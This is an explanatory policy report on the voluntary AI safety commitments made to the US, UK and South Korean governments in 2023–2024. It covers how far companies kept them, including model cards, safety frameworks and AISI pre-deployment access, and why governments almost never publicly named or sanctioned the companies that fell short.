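# Why governments that brokered voluntary AI commitments rarely sanctioned companies that fell short

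## What AI companies promised governments, and what a sanction could have been

In 2023 and 2024 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea asked the leading AI developers to make public promises about safety, and the developers agreed. The promises mostly concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which in mid-2023 meant systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Officials feared that stronger successors might help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and few laws dealt with such systems. Promises were quicker to obtain than statutes. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said the promises offered "some measure of accountability" during the time it would take to make binding rules.

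A voluntary commitment here is a public promise that a company makes to a government but is not legally required to keep. Companies kept some of these promises late or only in part and did not keep others, and the governments that had obtained them rarely did more than restate what they expected. Judging that record requires knowing what the companies promised, who was supposed to check, and what a government could have done to a company that fell short. The three sets of promises that matter here all predate the White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026.

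### The White House commitments, July 2023

President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. On 21 July the White House announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple was the last to join, on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

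The full text of the eight promises is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies undertook to:

1. Test new models by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do, using both their own staff and independent experts. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
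2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report faults, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, for instance with a watermark.
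6. Publish a report on every significant new model.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can check the promise to publish reports more easily than most of the others, because they can see whether a report exists. These reports, called model cards or system cards, describe how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. The White House text is fairly specific about the contents: the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be responsible, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

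The July promises about particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any model no better than GPT-4. A company well behind OpenAI could therefore keep releasing models without having to report on any of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published that September for the second round, instead applies the promises to any model stronger than the company's own best. This made more sense for firms like Salesforce or Adobe that were not trying to build frontier models.

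Neither text gave anyone the job of checking compliance, set a date by which a company had to show results, or included a penalty. The companies were to start "immediately", and they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the exercise "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The closest the administration came to saying what would follow a breach was its undertaking, in the July fact sheet, to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Wang, Huang and colleagues, academics at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, later did some of the checking. They scored sixteen companies on their public behaviour, and the average was 54%.

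### The Bletchley testing arrangement, November 2023

None of the eight White House promises committed companies to let a government test their models. The first promise provides for outside testing, but by independent experts whom the company chooses. The British government pursued pre-deployment access, which means letting a government body test a model before its public release, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the world should not rely on developers "to mark their own homework".

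Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do the testing, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. (Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.) AISI is part of a ministry. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and that companies share information with it voluntarily.

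The agreement is a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The government participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks the day before but is not listed. The company participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

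Accounts differ on what the companies agreed to. In the chair's statement, participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers working together on testing, and acknowledged that tests should take place before and after deployment. No company undertakes in it to hand over a model. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given the same day, Sunak (2023) went further, announcing a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" and the companies' consent to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. A week later the technology ministry was more definite still, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It reported that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models", and ministers welcomed commitments to work with AISI on pre-deployment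 testing. By February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) had returned to the milder wording that countries and companies "recognised the importance of collaborating". A company that refused AISI access would have broken the promise Sunak announced, but arguably not the one in the chair's statement, which lists its name.

Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that models "developed within their countries" received outside evaluations. Most of the participating companies were American, so this wording gave Washington the main responsibility for them, although the statement left other governments free to protect their own citizens. The only date in the statement was a target for AISI, which was to have its tests ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. The companies had no deadline and faced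 no consequence for refusing. AISI, which described itself as "a secondary check", said in February 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and would choose by estimated risk, using indicators such as the amount of computing power used in training.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, are the most detailed of the three sets. They centre on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it will measure and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The UK government had outlined the idea seven months earlier in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), guidance that it stressed was not mandatory. Under that guidance, a company sets its thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares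 to pause development or release if the safeguards are not in place.

Sixteen companies signed up. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists them with their home countries:

| Home country | Companies |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
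| Canada | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI |
| China | Zhipu.ai |

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the original text, which has eight paragraphs under three outcomes. Under the first outcome, that companies manage the risks of their models effectively, they promise to assess those risks at every stage of a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate". They also promise to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how they will stay below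 them and what they will do if a model crosses one. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to keep improving their methods.

The second outcome is internal accountability. Companies assign roles, responsibilities and resources to keep the promises they made under the first.

The third is transparency. Companies report publicly on how they are carrying all this out, unless doing so would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the sensitive details with trusted parties, including their home governments. They also explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company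 that gave no government access to its models could keep this promise by saying so.

The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices that condensed the eight White House promises. Companies that had never dealt with the Biden administration, including Samsung and Zhipu.ai, therefore took on those promises too.

Unlike the earlier commitments, these had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", held in February 2025. The text provides for no outside body to check compliance, which the companies were to demonstrate themselves by publishing. The governments it mentions are mostly "home governments", defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. By the table above, the United States was home government to nine of the original sixteen companies, South Korea to two and the United Kingdom to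 none, although Google DeepMind operates from London.

The commitments set no penalty for a breach. A company that changes its approach promises only to disclose the change and explain why. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the frameworks companies later published, argues that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging them. Governments did plan to develop a standard of their own. On the summit's second day, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk and to discuss proposals in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

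Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected law to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

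### Shortfalls, and the responses open to a government

A shortfall is a promise that a company breaks, keeps late or keeps only in part, whether or not the company agrees that it fell short. The Bletchley arrangement produced an early example. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers had agreed to give AISI access to their systems before release, and Politico reported in late April 2024 that three had not yet done so.

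A sanction is a penalty that a government imposes on a company for falling short of a commitment. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access, a spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". That reply imposed no penalty on the three developers. The ministry would have sanctioned them if it had published their names and kept them out of the Seoul summit until AISI had access.

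Governments had a range of responses to choose from. From mildest to strongest:

1. A private question. An official rings the company and asks where the report or the framework is. This may well work, and outsiders would rarely hear of it, but it imposes no cost and so is not a sanction.
2. A public finding. The government states that a named company has missed a named promise. Sanctions start here, since formal censure can hurt a company with customers, investors and staff. It needs no new powers. The British government already kept a public page for the Seoul commitments and could have noted there who had published a framework and who had not.
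3. Exclusion from meetings or contracts. Summits and White House meetings confer standing, and a host can decline to invite. Contracts are worth more. In September 2023 the White House said that draft guidance on how federal agencies buy and use AI would come out soon, and a government can make a kept promise a condition of purchase.
4. Enforcement under existing law. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal, but a company that tells the public it tests its models, and does not, may be deceiving consumers. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that do that. AISI has no comparable power.
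5. New law. A legislature can turn the promise into a duty, with an inspector and fines, or a ban on release, for those who ignore it. Such a law would normally reach only later conduct, so a company might never pay for the original shortfall. It would also end the White House commitments on the issues it covered, since the companies had offered those only until regulation arrived.

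## How well companies kept the White House commitments, and how Washington responded

The White House commitments had no inspector, and there is no known official assessment of whether the companies kept them. The most thorough outside assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen signatories on what each had made public by 31 December 2024.

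### How the scoring worked

The White House text mixes specific actions with general aims and doesn't define how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore used its wording to split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company describes its security practices for weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Each of the other promises became two to seven indicators.

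For each company, the researchers read blog posts, technical reports, model cards, policies and safety frameworks, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They counted only what the company itself had published, excluding news reports, leaks and outside analysis. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to vague wording in the promises. A company's score is the percentage of the 30 points that it earned.

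OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points, or 83.3%. It earned all three points for red-teaming because the report on its o1 model described testing across the risk areas the White House had listed, and it had set up a network of outside testers. It also earned all four points for sharing information: three for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and one for agreeing to give the institute access to new models.

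The five points OpenAI missed show how strictly the researchers sometimes read the commitments. They found no programme against insider threats and no mention of a trust and safety team. The o1 report discussed safety problems but gave no full account of the model's limitations, and OpenAI's usage policies listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones. The last point, which no company earned, was for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers decided that it dealt with what AI can do and left out its nature, limitations and impact.

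Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%. It belonged to the consortium, described what its models could do, and published work on AI safety and privacy. It had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | OpenAI's points | Apple's points | Average, all sixteen companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 53% |
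| Protect model weights | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who find faults | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35% |

### Which companies and promises did badly

The sixteen companies scored 53.3% on average, though different versions of the paper's abstract give 52%, 53% and 54%. OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), Amazon and Meta (66.7% each), and IBM (53.3%). The other nine scored 50% or less.

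Companies that joined earlier scored higher on average. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, although one of them, Inflection, scored only 36.7%. The eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed anything, and the study cannot test whether it did.

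The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. Forum membership was enough to earn two points, worth about seven percentage points, so the scoring itself explains part of the 34-point gap but not most of it.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 22.9%, and ten of them scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best among the companies that build their own leading models, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme against insider threats. The average is inflated because Palantir got full marks by default, as the researchers did not regard it as a frontier developer. With a zero for Palantir, the average drops to about 17%, the figure in the abstract.

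Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report faults. This is harder to excuse than silence about security, because a company might keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, but a reward scheme has to be publicized to attract people.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, both through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon did not. The researchers required evidence that a company had shared nonpublic information, and did not count selling AI to federal agencies or testifying before Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies whose published red-teaming covered every area on the White House list. The researchers found no evidence that Amazon, for instance, had tested for self-replication.

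Companies did better overall on the reporting promise, but they reported more on capabilities than on safety. All sixteen described what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, which had to cover severe risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons. Five companies published the results of adversarial testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI did both.

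Points given by default inflated the 92% average score for marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, but the researchers gave them all four points, which raised each one's total by 13 percentage points. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from defaults of one kind or another. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84%, and only Apple scored zero, so companies seem to have kept this promise fairly well.

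### How far the scores measure broken promises

A score of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises, mainly because Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed. A practice that a company never published earned nothing, yet only one of the eight promises, the one on reports, required companies to publish anything. The researchers accept that fully describing how a company protects its model weights could weaken the protection. But they argue that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

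Companies were also scored on their flagship models, whether or not those models were powerful enough to be covered by the July 2023 commitments. Microsoft was scored on Phi-4, a small model, and lost the point on safety evaluations because the Phi-4 report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Microsoft could answer that it had not promised such a report for Phi-4.

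Other scoring choices raised companies' scores. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Cohere earned its point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public testing challenge. A report got the same score whether it came out on the day of its model's release or months later.

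The result on safety evaluations holds up best against all this, because the commitment was to publish a report. A company that had a model within the scope and published no report fell short, even if it tested the model privately.

### What companies told the Brennan Center

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, carried out a second check. On 18 December 2024 it began writing to signatories to ask what they had done on each promise, and it set a deadline of 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. It also asked companies that had signed the AI Elections Accord, a February 2024 pledge to counter deceptive AI content in elections, about that pledge. The published emails include answers on the White House promises from Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI. Microsoft replied only about elections.

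Most of the replies list activities and claim success. Ellen Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, wrote that the company continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments", and cited its testing of the Nova models and the invisible watermarks in the images and video they produce. Google went through all eight promises in order. On sharing information with companies and governments, it mentioned a National Science Foundation research programme, its signing of the Seoul commitments and its work with industry groups. None of those entries describes Google giving a government unpublished information about a model's risks, which fits the zero that Wang and colleagues gave the company.

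Inflection's reply was the most candid, perhaps unintentionally, and reads as an account of promises it had yet to carry out. Eighteen months after promising independent testing, the company said it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models. It had no formal watermarking system yet. It had also promised to report publicly, and said it planned to provide regular reports. The July 2023 text might excuse Inflection if none of its later models was powerful enough to be covered, but the company did not make that argument.

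The same reply also shows what the study could miss. Inflection wrote that it encrypted its model weights and let only staff who had passed additional background checks handle them. The study gave it zero on weights because it had found nothing from Inflection on that subject before the end of 2024. On watermarking, the study gave Inflection full marks even though it had no formal system, because its flagship models generated no sound or images.

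Palantir argued that most of the promises did not fit it, since they were meant for companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and its own business is software that uses them. It had signed in the "spirit" of supporting safe AI. This is a reasonable point about the White House's choice of signatories, and Wang and colleagues similarly recommend fitting promises to what each company does. Stability AI, which signed in September 2023, told the Center that it set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after promising internal testing.

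Nobody verified these answers. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) based its ratings on the companies' written claims, which it took as truthful, and covered only the elections accord. In its main analysis of the accord, the Brennan Center described substantive replies as a form of voluntary accountability "at a time when many governments have failed to require it".

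### OpenAI and the timing of system cards

OpenAI's reply shows that a company can keep the reporting promise late. It told the Center that it "regularly" published system cards for the new frontier systems it deployed, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, a list that closely follows the White House text. One of its examples was the GPT-4o card, dated August 2024.

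OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May. It said at the time that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks, so the delay was in publication rather than testing. Still, people used the company's new flagship for about three months without the full report. OpenAI had been quicker with DALL·E 3, its image generator, publishing that card before release, according to the same reply.

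Whether this counts as a shortfall depends on how one reads the promise. The White House asked for reports on significant new models but set no date, so OpenAI could argue that August was soon enough. But a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to adopt a model, and many had already decided by August. The study's scoring did not reflect the delay, because any card published by the end of 2024 earned its points. The study also did not cover anything released in 2025, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

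### What the Biden White House said

Besides reminders, the White House's July 2023 fact sheet had promised "decisive action to keep Americans safe". A year later officials were thanking them.

For the first anniversary, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories for MIT Technology Review how they had addressed each promise. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information, outside reporting of faults and public reports. Wang and colleagues later found broadly the same with much more evidence. The Benton Institute's summary of the article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), describes "some welcome progress, with big caveats" and adds that it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

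In Heikkilä's article, Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, said that the White House was "grateful for the progress leading companies have made" on their promises, beyond what Biden's executive order of October 2023 required. That order had made some reporting to the government compulsory. In the published part of her statement, Patterson praised the companies as a group and mentioned no promise that any of them had yet to keep. Days later, the White House announced that Apple had signed the commitments.

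MLex also reported in 2024 that Biden officials were happy with the progress so far. The same article described a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a private digital rights group, which accused OpenAI of failing to meet reporting commitments that came from the executive order rather than the 2023 promises.

Officials had some reason to be satisfied. Companies had done more red-teaming, and the administration had moved on to an order that could impose requirements on them. Officials may also have pressed individual companies in private, which would leave no public trace. But by July 2024 a journalist had used a questionnaire to work out which promises were lagging, and the White House could have done the same. In the journalist's article, Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that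 without a comprehensive federal law the best the US could do was demand that companies follow through. The Biden White House is not known to have publicly made that demand of any particular company.

### What the Trump White House has said

After the November 2024 election, it was unclear whether the commitments would last once President Biden left office. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, found that only a handful of companies would say publicly whether they were still keeping them.

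Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues point out that he did not cancel the voluntary commitments. Revoking the order did not end them under their own terms either, because it put no regulation in their place. The Trump White House made no known statement holding companies to the 2023 promises or releasing them from those promises. It obtained promises of its own in the White House Accord of September 2026.

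Lack of information cannot explain this silence after August 2025, when anyone could consult the study's scores for all sixteen companies, with a reason and usually a source for each point. An official who disagreed with the scoring could have asked the low scorers for evidence, starting with the eleven that had earned no point for safety evaluations. Neither administration is known to have done so in public, to have named a company as falling short of the 2023 promises, or to have sanctioned one.

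## How well companies kept the Seoul commitments, and how London and Seoul responded

British ministers were better placed than the White House to know when a company had fallen short, because AISI is part of the technology ministry and they could find out which developers had handed over a model and when. MPs and journalists repeatedly asked ministers about this between 2024 and 2026 but learned little.

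### Access to models before release

In November 2023 the government told the House of Commons that it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", and called this "truly a game changer" (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023, republished by the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament). By the following April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly still not given AISI a model before release, though Google DeepMind had, according to a Politico story relayed in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

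That is a second-hand account, though Anthropic did not seem to consider itself bound. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that month that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*. His view was reasonable, since AISI was only months old and short of capacity.

In late May 2024, a week after the Seoul summit, the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the reported problems as, "if accurate, a major concern" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The MPs asked the government to say which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes it asked for. They also asked for a list of the models AISI had failed to get, with the reasons. If a developer had refused access, they wanted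 ministers to name it and publish its justification, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

Naming a company in this way would have been a mild sanction. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called on ministers from his own party to do it, and he repeated the call in the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. When Computer Weekly asked the ministry whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, the ministry did not respond.

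This was the committee's last report before the general election of July 2024, so the reply came from the new Labour government, in January 2025. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, the government said that AISI was still working with multiple developers, but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. The law firm Wiggin reports that the government also said it was still working on agreements for access to models before and after their release. Sunak had announced fourteen months earlier that access was agreed.

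Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to keep some details of testing private, since a developer would not want its rivals to learn that an unreleased model exists or what weaknesses testers found in it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold whether a company gave access to a model that has since gone on sale. Claude 3, for instance, had been public for ten months by January 2025, so disclosing whether AISI had seen it before release would have told competitors very little.

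The companies became more cooperative. By August 2024 Anthropic was sharing some of its models with the British institute, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024), which did not specify whether this happened before release. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but Tech Policy Press could not establish whether it had shared any earlier. Officials may have secured this cooperation by asking privately, in which case their public silence was part of the method. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government published neither the original refusals nor any later reversals.

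### Safety frameworks that missed the Paris deadline

The only clear deadline in the Seoul commitments was for each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published one. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve as of December, out of twenty signatories, four of which joined after the original sixteen.

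| Signed | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 | No framework on the list |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Later | Magic, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.ai |

Six of the original sixteen were therefore missing from the list ten months after the deadline. A March 2025 copy of it, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already included the other ten, so none of the six was added between March and December.

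METR's list is unofficial and may omit a company that published something METR did not regard as a framework. Some of the six could also argue that they do not build frontier models, but they promised a framework without that condition, and any company that thought the promise did not fit its business could have said so publicly.

The companies had also agreed on what the frameworks should contain. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded a week after the summit that most of the sixteen, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the commitment. A company could fail that standard over one missing detail, so this finding is weaker evidence about any particular company than its failure to publish a framework would be.

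xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell between the two groups. In February 2025 it published an eight-page draft, which was enough to get it onto METR's list, and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed that deadline, as The Midas Project noticed and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. (Çelebi places the Seoul summit in February, as does the TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024. The February summit was the one in Paris.) A later version of xAI's framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, begins by declaring that it complies with a Californian transparency law, according to xAI (2025).

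An official could have checked this promise in an afternoon by searching the web for each signatory, without technical skill, access to models or confidential information. Yet the British government is not known to have named any company that missed the deadline. The change log on its page about the commitments has only two entries, one for the page's publication and one for the addition of new signatories just before the Paris summit. The government was still recruiting companies at that point, shortly before several existing signatories broke the promise.

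### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was one of the companies that published a framework, and in 2024 its laboratory Google DeepMind was reportedly the only one of four to give AISI early access. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 led to the most public dispute over the Seoul commitments.

Google advertised the model as its most capable yet and as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. When Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked why for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether Google had submitted the model to AISI or its American counterpart, though earlier generations of Gemini had gone to AISI. Google had still not published a card a week later.

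Google then published the report in stages. About three weeks after the release, it put out a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. TIME reported that these found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. In May Google said that a more detailed technical report would accompany the final version of the model. A longer report appeared in late June, three months after the public began using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

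### What ministers said in July 2025

The technology secretary received three written questions about the Seoul commitments that summer, and Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered all of them. The first, dated 24 June, was whether the secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). The second was what assessment he had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025, separate entry).

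Clark gave both the same reply, word for word, on 2 and 7 July. "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements," she wrote. AISI was discussing with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, how to put their safety frameworks into practice. The government welcomed Google's "recently published framework", which prioritised the risk of deception by AI models, and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

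Clark had been asked for an assessment of Google's conduct over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but her answer gave none and did not mention the model. She did not say whether the ministry thought the model card was late, whether AISI had received the model, or whether the discussions with Google had covered either matter. She could have answered the question by saying that the government had made no assessment. Instead she praised Google for a new framework, although nobody had complained that it lacked one.

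The third question was what the government was doing to help ensure that all the signatories honoured their promises. Clark's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), consists of the same sentences about expectations and discussions, without the praise for Google. Clark did not explain what would happen to a company that broke its agreement, or mention the companies whose frameworks were by then almost five months late.

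The minister did not claim that anyone had asked blunt questions about Gemini in private. Such questions may have been part of the "ongoing discussions", and AISI had reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose models it wanted to test.

### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

Seven weeks after the second answer, on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word. The campaign group PauseAI had organised their open letter, and its volunteers had emailed MPs to ask for signatures. The text, in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), describes the release as "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to do three things:

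1. Define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model.
2. Publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government bodies and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The list has since grown to 63, but only 14 are members of the House of Commons. Most of the others sit in the House of Lords or in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ministers answer mainly to the Commons, so 14 of its 650 members did not put much pressure on them. The signatories addressed the letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive and asked nothing of ministers, although the government had obtained the promise and had just declined to say whether Google had kept it.

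Google replied through the press. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI and other outside testers, the spokesperson said, and "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". (Nolan dates the summit to February 2024, another slip for May.)

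Google was more specific with TIME, which had earlier failed to get an answer on the same point. It said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and a group of outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research and Dreadnode. But AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Both of Google's statements can be true, since AISI can check a model already in public use. The statement to Nolan left out the timing, which was why the question mattered.

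AISI must have known when it got the model. Clark left that date out of her answers in July, and the company whose conduct was in question made it public in August.

### Which promises Google missed

Several separate commitments apply to the episode, though the signatories treated it as one broken promise. Google's defence is stronger on some of these commitments than on others.

Google's case for having kept the Seoul commitments is strongest on testing. Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally before release, as the commitments require, and no public evidence contradicts this. The commitments left outside evaluations largely to the companies' judgement, so giving AISI the model late did not clearly break them. The delay did break the agreement as Sunak announced it at Bletchley, though arguably not the chair's statement, which was vaguer.

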